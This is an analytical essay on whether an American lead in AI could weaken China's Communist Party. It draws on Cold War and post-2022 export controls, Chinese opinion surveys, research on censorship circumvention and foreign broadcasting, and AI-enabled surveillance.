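Soviet computing lagged behind American computing. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of continuing with their own designs. The first copies came into use in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) cites a 1985 CIA study that found the Soviet Union was producing exact replicas of Intel and Motorola chips about five years after the originals.

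CoCom can account for only part of that lag. A country that copies finished products will always be behind, however easily it can buy them. Soviet factories also had stronger incentives to meet production targets than to improve their products, and they had no large consumer market to learn from. Nobody can say with much confidence how many of the five years CoCom caused.

The controls probably hindered chip production more than chip design. A spy can smuggle out a chip, but copying it in large numbers takes precise machines, pure materials and engineers who know how to run the production line. CoCom restricted exports of the machines, and Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips in quantity. China has a similar difficulty today with the machines that print the finest circuits.

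The Soviet Union also worked hard to evade the controls. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents describing how Soviet agencies listed the Western technology they wanted and sent officers to steal or buy it.

Western companies helped too. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sellers described the machines on their export papers as a simpler model that the rules allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. After the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

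The sale probably sped up an improvement in Soviet submarines that was already under way. American officials said the machines had made the submarines much quieter and would cost billions of dollars to counter. But the submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. The Soviet navy had also learned from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviets, how easily the US Navy could hear its submarines.

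CoCom slowed Soviet technology somewhat, but it did more to make that technology expensive, because the Soviet Union had to pay for smuggling, spying and duplicate research. There is little evidence that it changed the government, except perhaps by adding to the economic decline that worried Gorbachev.

### Controls on Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others stopped selling Russia advanced chips and many other goods with military uses. The coalition was much larger than CoCom, and its members made nearly all the world's best chips, but China did not join.

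Russia's imports of goods that Ukraine's allies considered important on the battlefield dropped sharply at first and then largely recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, about 10% less than before the export controls. Many came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components, most from American companies. Western officials thought that by late 2023 Russia was making more missiles than before the invasion.

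There is better evidence that technology controls raise costs. Economists at the Bank of Finland reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the prices of controlled goods sold to Russia by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods sold to other buyers rose by 9%. Russia therefore got much less for its money in 2024 than the import totals suggest, although its government was at war and willing to pay.

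Russia's government became more repressive. The country's Freedom House score fell from 19 out of 100 in the 2022 report to 12 in the 2025 report, and Vladimir Putin won a fifth term in 2024 in an election without real opponents. Most of the added repression is explained by the war rather than the export controls. The most serious threat to Putin's rule in these years was the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023, which grew out of a quarrel with the army's leaders over how to run the war.

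It may be easier to deny a government advanced AI than missiles. A missile needs a handful of chips, often old, cheap ones that are also in millions of ordinary products. A company training a frontier AI model needs tens of thousands of the newest chips, which only a few companies can make, and a data centre to run them in. Smugglers can supply some of these chips, as the Supermicro case suggests, but hiding enough of them to close the gap is much harder. However, China may be better able to cope with controls than Russia, which has had to buy its way round them with an economy about a ninth the size of China's and no large chip industry of its own.

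## Would falling behind in AI cost the Chinese Communist Party its support?

Economic losses rarely bring down a single-party government, but public disappointment might. The Chinese Communist Party relies partly on performance legitimacy, the acceptance it earns by delivering results. An American lead in AI could make the party look much less competent.

Four things would have to happen before falling behind in AI changed the government. Chinese people would have to notice the gap and blame the Party for it. Enough of them would then have to act together despite the police. Finally, the elite would have to split, because a united leadership with a loyal army can usually survive being unpopular.

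### What people credit the government for

Harvard's Ash Center ran the longest independent survey of how satisfied Chinese people are with their government. The survey covered more than 31,000 people in eight rounds of face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports that satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93% over that period, while satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44% to 70%.

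Satisfaction rose fastest among poorer people and in inland regions, where the government had begun to spend more. Health insurance coverage rose from 43% of the population in 2006 to 95% in 2011. People were also more satisfied in places where roads were better and local governments spent a larger share of their budgets on education, health and welfare. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that opinion follows real changes in people's lives, and that slower growth could therefore weaken the Party's support.

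This is good evidence that performance matters, but it mostly concerns local performance. A villager who gets health insurance notices at once, but she may never learn that the best Chinese AI model is a year behind the best American one. A lag in AI would affect her opinion mainly through her income and the services she uses. The data also end in 2016, before the Covid lockdowns and the property slump.

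### How much of the support is real?

Truex's review of the research, *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), reports that every survey he has seen that uses direct questions finds high support for the government. He doubts that the true level is quite so high, because some people are afraid to answer honestly and others treat a survey like a school exam and look for the correct answer. Amodei hopes AI will help people overcome this preference falsification.

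Researchers use list experiments to try to measure trust in the government without asking people to state it openly. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018. They asked one group how many of four things it trusted: neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police. A second group got the same list plus the central government. Nobody had to say which items they trusted. If the first group had trusted 2.0 items on average and the second 2.8, about 80% of people would have trusted the central government.

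Nicholson and Huang's list experiment put the figure at 77%, compared with 90% when they asked directly. Other list experiments have produced different estimates of how much people exaggerate. Wenfang Tang found a gap of only four percentage points in a nationally representative survey in 2012 and 2013, but Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of about 25 points in an online survey published in 2019. Truex also cites Carter, Carter and Schick, whose online surveys in 2020 put support for Xi Jinping at about 95% with direct questions and 65 to 70% with a list.

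Fear may have grown between 2012 and 2020, but the studies also used different questions and reached different people. Online samples contain too many young, educated city-dwellers. List experiments could also overstate support if some people worry that the authorities are watching even an anonymous survey. Most Chinese people probably supported the government when these researchers asked, though far fewer than the official figure of 90% or more.

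People may also support the government but dislike what it does. In the same 2018 survey, Nicholson and Huang asked about the recent abolition of the presidential term limit. Among people who took a side, 60% said they supported it, but the list experiment put support at about 37%. The margin of error is too wide to rule out a majority in favour, but Xi's decision was clearly less popular than it looked.

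### How far behind would China fall?

Suppose AI raises American growth to 15% a year for ten years, while China keeps growing at 5%, about its official rate in recent years. The American economy would become 4.0 times as large and the Chinese economy 1.6 times as large. If the two countries had started with equal incomes per person, Americans would end up about 2.5 times as rich as Chinese people.

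This assumption is extreme because no large economy has grown by 15% a year for a decade, and because China would have to get almost nothing from AI in that time. If China instead followed the American path two years late, it would grow at 5% for two years and then at 15%. The income gap would reach about 1.2 to 1 after two years and then stop widening. With today's lag of about seven months, it would reach only 1.05 to 1. A lead of the size Anthropic wants would therefore produce a large income gap only if something also stopped China from using slightly older AI.

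Even in the extreme case, Chinese people would be 60% richer than before. If they judge the Party mainly by whether they are better off than they used to be, they might be fairly content.

Comparisons with other countries do affect how Chinese people judge their government, though. Huang (2015), in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society*, found that Chinese people who overestimated living conditions abroad thought worse of their own government. When he corrected their mistakes, they thought better of it, so the overestimates were at least part of the cause. A real American boom might therefore hurt the Party. But UC Merced's *Study* (2015), a summary of Huang's research, reports that most people in China already believed their country lagged behind the advanced West. They believed this in years when the Ash Center recorded satisfaction with the central government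 above 90%.

### Two Germanys and two Koreas

A gap of 2.5 to 1 is close to the one between West and East Germany in 1989, the year the East German government fell. Most estimates put West German output per person at two to three times the East German level, though they are rough because East German prices were a poor guide to value. The gap between the two Koreas is much larger, yet the Kim family is still in power in the North. South Korea's central bank estimated that income per person in 2024 was about 29 times as high in the South as in the North.

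East Germans knew that West Germany was richer, partly from West German television, and they could move there and receive citizenship. About three million people had left by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. East Germany's ruling party stayed in power for another 28 years, although West Germany was still plainly richer. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans could leave again. The gap in wealth had not suddenly widened that year. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. Several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were stationed in the country, and Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post on 18 October.

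North Koreans have much less chance to compare their country with the South, leave it or protest. The government punishes people for watching South Korean television, and it may punish the relatives of those who escape. It also has its own army and nuclear weapons, so no foreign patron can bring it down by withholding troops. North Korean officials have reason to fear that they would lose everything if Korea unified, which helps to keep them loyal.

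China differs from both. Its people can travel abroad, and many know a good deal about life there, but its government does not depend on a foreign army, and no richer Chinese state is large enough to absorb the country as West Germany absorbed East Germany.

Taiwan is a smaller democracy whose people are mostly of Chinese descent. Its output per person was more than 20 times China's in 1990 and about 2.5 times China's in 2024, at market exchange rates. The Party has therefore stayed in power for decades despite a gap at least as large as the one in the growth example. Those who hope that falling behind would cost the Party support can fairly answer that this gap was closing, so Chinese people could expect to catch up. If China began to fall behind again, they might lose that expectation, and nobody has yet seen how they would react.

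### Washington or Beijing?

Whether people blame the Party may depend on why China fell behind. If Chinese companies failed despite having all the chips they wanted, the Party would have few excuses. But the entente strategy relies on withholding chips from China, so the Party can truthfully say that foreigners are holding the country back.

CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 people by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that 79% already thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. 85% wanted China to retaliate when the United States raised tariffs, and their most common reason was national dignity.

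The Carter Center, an American charity, worked with Emory University to survey 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026 for *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*. In a trade war, 62% wanted China to retaliate even if this hurt its own economy. When asked how China should respond to American controls on chips, 40% chose restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers buy from China. Another 35% wanted more investment in Chinese chipmaking, 21% wanted to get round the controls through other countries, and only 4% wanted to negotiate.

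None of these answers lets a respondent blame Beijing. Respondents also answered direct questions, so people who hide their opinion of the Party could have hidden their opinion of its foreign policy too. The results show that blaming Washington is popular and safe, but not how many people privately blame their own government.

The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, which uses the same survey, found that 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security, up from 61% in the summer of 2025. The summer figure came from a smaller trial survey, so some of the rise may not be real. Of those who saw a threat, 83% cited Taiwan and 80% cited trade and economics, but only 31% cited political values such as democracy and human rights, which is less than a quarter of all respondents. This is encouraging for people who hope China will liberalize, but it suggests that policies such as chip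 controls could alienate people who don't object to democracy.

The Party can also influence who gets the blame. CISS had some respondents read news about trade with the United States before rating that country out of 100. Those who read negative reports gave it an average of 35, and those who read neutral ones gave it 50. When a few articles can move opinion this much, whoever controls the news has an advantage.

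Foreign pressure can also draw attention to problems at home. *China's domestic debates under shadow of geopolitics* (2025), from the German research institute MERICS, found that the trade conflict had made tackling the country's own economic problems seem more urgent in Chinese debates.

### How China's AI workers reacted

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best one OpenAI then sold. American technology shares fell sharply, and many Chinese people celebrated online. Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, suggested that DeepSeek might change the nation's destiny. The company was still months behind OpenAI, but people judged it by what they had expected from a Chinese firm short of chips. As long as Chinese companies stay fairly close, the chip export controls may lead people to see a lag as an achievement.

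The engineers who build China's AI models might be the first to lose patience with the Party, because they understand the gap better than anyone and the chip shortage makes their own work harder. In September 2026, though, much of their anger was directed at Anthropic. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post imagined Anthropic controlling the best AI forever, compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang reports that most comments on forums popular with Chinese technologists supported him, and that some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". A state-owned business newspaper covered his post sympathetically.

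These people had been unusually open to the outside world. According to Zhang, Chinese technologists long believed that they shared the ambitions of their American counterparts, but some now think that American AI companies are simply hostile to China. Online comments may not represent wider opinion, and an engineer who blamed Xi could not have said so there. But the American effort to stay ahead has clearly angered some of the people on whom the hope most depends.

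### From private doubt to a split at the top

Discontented people also need to know that others will join them. In Carter, Carter and Schick's 2020 surveys, only 8% of those who would not join a protest gave fear as their reason when asked directly. From the list experiment, they estimated that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

If all these people learned how many others agreed with them, protest could spread very quickly, as it did in East Germany. But they would probably need a shared grievance and an occasion to act on it. In November 2022 a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people thought Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds protested in many cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, and a few people in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. The protesters won a change in policy, as the government dropped most of its Covid controls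 within two weeks, but they gained no political freedom and the police tracked some of them down. Falling behind slowly in AI would give people no such occasion to act together.

It is also unclear how many critics want democracy. Truex describes a study in which Haemin Jee and Tongtong Zhang found that about 42% of people opposed the current authoritarian system when they could answer anonymously. About half of these critics also rejected multi-party democracy. Many of those who rejected it were well off and owed their position to the state, so they feared losing it under a new system. If China fell behind, they might support a more competent leader or a looser economic policy.

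Researchers disagree about whether educated Chinese people are more critical of the Party. Several studies in Truex's review find that people with higher status hold more liberal views, but in Carter, Carter and Schick's list experiments, college graduates supported the Party slightly more than people with little schooling did. If the list experiments are right, a lag in AI that mainly upset educated people would weaken the Party's support in a group where it is relatively strong.

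### Could the next decade be different?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period when most Chinese people were getting richer. In *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), the sociologist James Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a long improvement is followed by a sharp reversal, because people have learned to expect more. China could be entering such a reversal even without an American AI boom. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality* puts youth unemployment at nearly 20% and says that more than 200 million people do insecure gig work. It also describes growing anger in 2025 at scandals over privilege. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reports that when the Politburo met on the economy in July 2026, observers noted a more supportive tone but saw no major new stimulus.

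Young people may be the most disappointed if China falls behind. In the CISS survey, respondents aged 18 to 44 were the most optimistic about Chinese technology. According to a University of Pennsylvania account of Huang's later surveys, 97.5% of his 5,000 respondents overestimated China's popularity abroad. China Data Lab's *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public’s Views of China’s Global Standing* reports that younger people overestimated it more, and that correcting their mistakes changed how they judged China. A visible American boom might correct many mistakes at once among young people, who already struggle to find work.

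This is the strongest argument that the Party would lose support, but it depends more on jobs than on China's rank in AI. If AI replaces junior office workers, a China that adopted it quickly could have more unemployed graduates than one that lagged behind. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found that most people still felt positive about the economy between April and June 2025, despite falling property prices and weak spending. However, their survey came before any AI boom of the kind this argument assumes, and it asked about confidence directly, so some respondents may have hidden their doubts.

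Truex thinks the Party is probably not close to collapse, and warns American policymakers against treating regime change as a plausible goal. But he sees an opening for moderate reform once Xi leaves power, because many high-status people want a more open country. Falling behind in AI might then give a reformer in the leadership evidence that Xi's policies had failed. A hardliner could use the same lag to argue that China needed more discipline and a larger chip industry, and American export controls would make that argument easier to believe.

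## Can outside information open a closed society?

Democracies with a lead in AI might also change autocracies by bringing people there uncensored information. Amodei thinks democracies would probably only have to counter malicious attacks and "unblock the free flow of information", and wouldn't need to send propaganda.

Outside information can open a closed society only if it gets past the censor, people want it, and it changes what they do together. Most studies of broadcasting and the internet test only one of these conditions, so a positive result for one is weak evidence that the others hold.

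### Getting past the censor

The United States set up Radio Free Europe in 1950 to broadcast to Eastern Europe, and soon added Radio Liberty for the Soviet Union. The stations tried to sound like the local stations listeners would have had in a free country. The Soviet Union spent heavily on jamming them, but jamming worked poorly outside big cities. R. Eugene Parta, who ran audience research for the stations, estimated from interviews with Soviet travellers that roughly a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station in a typical week in the 1980s.

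The broadcasts' effect on listeners is harder to determine because, as Kern and Hainmueller (2009) point out in *Opium for the Masses*, people who chose to listen to Radio Liberty almost certainly already had different politics from those who didn't.

People in China can get around the Great Firewall, the government's system for blocking foreign websites, with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, report that these tools cost at most about $25 a month, but that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them. The government disrupted some of the cheaper ones during the annual session of parliament and left most alone for the rest of the year, presumably because businesses needed them. An AI service that works in China on an ordinary day might therefore fail in a crisis,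 when the government would try much harder to block it.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, should be harder to block because it sends signals directly to small dishes, so a government can't stop them by switching off the national network. After the protests of 2022, Iranians smuggled in many thousands of terminals, and in 2025 Iran's parliament made using them a crime. In January 2026, during nationwide protests, the government cut off nearly all ordinary internet access and jammed Starlink, which badly slowed the service in some areas. Some people still sent out videos of the crackdown. But security forces killed more than 3,000 people by the government's own count, and the protests ended within weeks.

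Few Iranians could have used Starlink even without the jamming. If there were 100,000 terminals and ten people shared each one, they would have served about 1% of the population. Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones would reach more people, but a government could try to jam those too. It could also pressure the satellites' owner. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Beijing had sought assurances that he would not sell Starlink in China, where his car company Tesla has a large factory.

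Democracies may also stop paying for the information they send. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cut off funding for Radio Free Asia, which broadcast in Mandarin, Tibetan, Uyghur and other languages. The station stopped producing news that October and resumed broadcasting to China on a smaller scale in early 2026. Radio Free Europe stayed on air with the help of lawsuits and emergency European Union funding.

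### Do people want it?

Chen and Yang ran an experiment in Beijing from 2015 to 2017 to test the effects of access to uncensored internet. They recruited 1,800 university students, though *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives the number as roughly 1,400. They gave a randomly chosen group free tools to bypass censorship for 18 months. For the first four months, some students also got newsletters about foreign websites, then news quizzes with small cash prizes.

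Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used them to read foreign news. Students who got both the tools and the encouragement went from spending almost no time on the New York Times' Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with about 12.9 minutes a week for American subscribers on the newspaper's site. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for access themselves.

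Reading foreign news also changed their opinions. SCCEI reports that their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower than that of students without access, and that they were 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. Across all measures of knowledge, attitudes and plans, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct political action such as protesting. Some of the students most likely to want reform apparently responded by planning to leave.

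The news did not spread far either. When one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. If she had three roommates who would otherwise have missed the story, she would inform about 0.4 of them on average. A story that each reader passes to fewer than one other person soon stops spreading. Chen and Yang observed only roommates, so they may have missed students who told other friends. Their model still suggests that Chinese censorship could survive even if far more students had free access.

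According to the same model, censorship could fail if all the students were also encouraged to read foreign news, because enough of them would then read it for the whole student population to learn of sensitive events. Amodei's plan to unblock information therefore lacks a necessary step, which is persuading people that the information is worth reading. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

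The Chinese government has sometimes accidentally created demand for ways around its censorship. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, it suddenly blocked Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked the response using location-tagged posts, app rankings and page views. About 53% of Instagram's users in mainland China kept using it. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight. Hobbs and Roberts estimate, very roughly, that 8 to 16 million people got round the firewall to stay on Instagram.

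Many then found other blocked sites. The number of new Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600% that day. Nearly 80% of the first accounts that new users followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport, but within a day or two these users were discussing Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users were. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those on the 1989 massacre, also got many more views. Most of these people wanted their photos back, and they came across political content because the firewall blocked that too.

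A crisis can have a similar effect. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that people who went looking for news about the virus also came across sensitive material unrelated to it.

Someone who already uses an AI model for homework or code can ask it a political question without looking for a foreign news site. This is the best argument that AI could succeed where those sites have not.

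### Does it turn people against the government?

Evidence from East Germany suggests that a popular foreign service can do the opposite. West German television reached most of the country, but hills and distance kept it out of most of the Dresden district in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller used this gap in reception to test whether watching West German television weakened support for the East German government. They used a survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

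Kern and Hainmueller compared districts because comparing viewers with non-viewers can mislead, since unhappy people may have been more eager to watch. That simpler comparison shows almost no difference in support. About 97% of people outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about 30% in Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller divided the difference in support between the two areas by this 67-percentage-point difference in viewing. For example, if support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden on their four-point scale, the estimated effect on people who watched only because they could get a signal would be 0.15 points.

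Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television raised support for the East German government by 11 to 15%. Viewers were also clearly happier with their leisure options. They conclude that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

Fear could have affected the answers, although respondents filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn. Fear would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden were more or less afraid than people elsewhere. The reliance on a single district is a more serious limitation. Dresden resembled the other districts in living conditions and 1946 voting, but it may have differed in ways that don't appear in the statistics.

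The survey also ended months before the crisis of 1989, when viewers had more reason to watch the news. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* summarizes research that compared weekly audience ratings from East German state television with the content of West German news during that year's exodus. The research found that censoring news of the exodus increased public disapproval. Perhaps West German television, which had made viewers more content in a quiet year, made it obvious during the crisis that their government was lying.

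Meeting people from the West may have mattered more than watching them on television. After 1972, West Germans could visit some East German districts more easily than others. During the revolution, the districts that were easier to visit had more protests, and the communists won fewer votes there.

The broadest evidence on the effects of internet access comes from Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*. They matched surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. At that rate, giving everyone access would lower confidence by about 6 points.

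Guriev and colleagues found that internet access reduced confidence in government only in countries that did not censor the internet. The effect was larger where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. This partly supports Amodei, because it suggests that uncensored information hurts governments that have something to hide. The least corrupt governments gained support. But in Europe populist parties benefited most, and other opposition parties gained nothing. The researchers can explain why people lose confidence in a government better than they can explain whom people turn to next.

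### What people know about each other

Protesting alone is dangerous, but it is usually much safer to protest with 100,000 others, so each person's decision depends on what she expects others to do. To act together, people need common knowledge, which means that each knows the others share a view, knows that the others know this too, and so on.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town want the mayor to resign, and each would march only if she expected 500 others to come. An AI model privately tells each of them that nearly everyone wants him gone. None of them knows that the others got the same message, so none can count on the others to turn up. If somebody instead announces this over a loudspeaker in the crowded main square, they all hear it and see everyone else hear it.

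An AI adviser on everyone's phone is more like the private message. It could tell users that everyone was getting the same message, but they would have to believe it, and the police could run a fake version to see who responded.

Public protest can create common knowledge if people find out about it. According to Time magazine, dissidents secretly filmed the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 and smuggled the tape to the West. West German television then showed viewers across East Germany that the security forces had withdrawn without shooting.

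If foreign television ever helped people act together, it should have done so during the East German protests of 1989 and 1990. *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015) describes a study by Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern, who used police, secret police and other records of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. Counties that could receive West German television were no more likely to have protests than counties that could not, after the researchers accounted for more than 20 other differences. This was true both before and after the Berlin Wall fell. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) excerpts an earlier article in which Kern reached a similar conclusion.

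These studies compare places with and without a signal, so they can't show what would have happened if nobody in East Germany had received one. People in Dresden could hear the news from relatives elsewhere, and some of it happened in their own city. In early October, trains carrying refugees to the West passed through Dresden, and crowds fought the police at the station. Still, the studies make it unlikely that protest depended on seeing the broadcasts at home.

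Learning that others will protest can even keep people away. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues surveyed students in Hong Kong before an annual democracy march in 2016 and told some of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt the march could do without them. But this march was legal and fairly safe, so people might respond differently to a first protest in Beijing, which would be illegal and dangerous.

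China's censors seem to worry more about people organising than about what they think. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets, even posts that supported the government. An AI model that made its users privately more critical might therefore worry the Communist Party less than one that helped them organise.

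### An AI adviser for dissidents

The evidence for Amodei's AI version of Popović is indirect. AI models can change people's minds. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

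These people had volunteered to talk to a model in a country where the conversation could not get them arrested. A Chinese dissident would have to trust a foreign company with her plans, and she could go to prison if the model invented facts. The Chinese government can also build persuasive models.

Chinese people also have trouble getting the best American models, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI also blocked Chinese developers who had been using its models through their own software. Many users go through resellers, who may sell their conversations. Tighter limits on access, meant to stop Chinese labs from copying American models, would remove one of the ways the lead was supposed to change China.

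Most Chinese users therefore use a Chinese model. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to keep a bank of questions that their models should refuse, and make sure the models refuse at least 95% of them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. If people pick up political information while using AI for other things, these models give the Party the advantage that Amodei hopes democracies will have.

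A model that runs on the user's own computer would be the hardest AI service to block, because people can pass copies around on memory sticks and a firewall can't switch off a copy that is already on a laptop. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model that runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Even Chinese models can be used this way. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result.

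But nobody needs an AI lead to get outside information into a closed society. The leading models are closed-weight and run in data centres, so a government can try to cut the connection to them. A user can learn from a small offline model how Popović's movement organised, but not what happened this morning or who else is ready to march. The police can also find the model if they search the user's computer.

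### What else has to be in place

Popović's own success depended on much more than good advice. By 2000 his movement, Otpor, had thousands of activists across Serbia, and most of the opposition had united behind one candidate for president. When Milošević tried to deny that he had lost the September election, opposition observers had their own vote count. Hundreds of thousands of people went to Belgrade on 5 October, and most of the police did not try to stop them. The count was powerful because it came when people wanted it and had organisations that could act on it.

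Leipzig also had some organisation before the crowds came. Churches there had held weekly prayers for peace since 1982, so people who wanted to protest in 1989 already knew where to gather on Monday evenings.

Information can also affect a government through elections. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when only one national television channel was independent of the government. They estimated that access to the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Because the ballot was secret, voters could act on what they had seen without a movement or common knowledge.

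Encouraging people who have no chance of winning can get them killed. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some Radio Free Europe broadcasts urged Hungarians to keep fighting and implied that Western help might come. It did not, and about 2,500 Hungarians died.

China has no contested national elections and no groups that could lead a movement. Outside information would probably matter most in a sudden crisis or a struggle over who succeeds Xi, when people would be looking for news and officials might be unsure whom to obey. A foreign AI service would be much more useful then if Chinese people had already used and trusted it for years, but neither Beijing nor the American AI companies currently allow them to use one.

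## Does AI make autocracies harder to change?

Both police and dissidents can use AI, but the police can afford far more of it. If AI makes opponents easier to find and stop, the Communist Party might survive economic strain or public disappointment that would have brought down an earlier dictatorship. Premise 3, that the regime cannot offset the pressure on it, would then be false.

### When soldiers and police refuse

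Dictators have always needed the help of many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers, which together made roughly one for every 60 people in the country. Any of them could hold back what they knew, and any soldier or policeman could fail to turn up.

On 9 October 1989 the East German government had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militia ready for a demonstration in Leipzig. Some of the militia stayed away. The acting head of the local Party, Helmut Hackenberg, phoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the senior official who answered, promised to call back. Hackenberg did not want to order a massacre on his own authority, and he had let the demonstrators pass by the time Krenz called.

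In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed to take the Russian parliament, where a large crowd was protecting Yeltsin. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's best assault unit, refused to storm the building, and senior air force and airborne commanders also held back. The coup collapsed after three days.

An officer's refusal to obey doesn't always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army declined to lead his troops into Beijing. The Party jailed him, and his army went in under other officers. A government can replace one reluctant general, but it's in trouble if officers become reluctant faster than it can replace them.

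### How AI could replace them

AI could reduce this dependence. It can do the work of informers by searching messages and camera footage. It can help the police arrest organisers early, so that soldiers don't have to face a crowd. Eventually, armed drones could shoot protesters in place of soldiers.

In his January essay, Amodei imagines AI compiling a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. He also imagines millions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen. His main fear about such weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

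Suppose a crackdown needs ten commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If the crackdown needs only two commanders, the chance is 81%. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal makes the next more likely, which gives a ruler even more reason to want to depend on fewer commanders.

There is good evidence that AI can do some of the work of informers and help prevent protests. The drone army is still a forecast, since no government has yet put down an uprising with weapons that choose their own targets.

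### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), who studied facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy*. They matched three kinds of records. The first was a set of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database built from news reports. The second was nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one of these contracts, from 2018, a city police force in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third was a register of the software the facial-recognition companies produced.

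The first finding was that unrest led the police to buy AI. Purchases rose in the three months after an episode, and the police bought more high-resolution cameras too.

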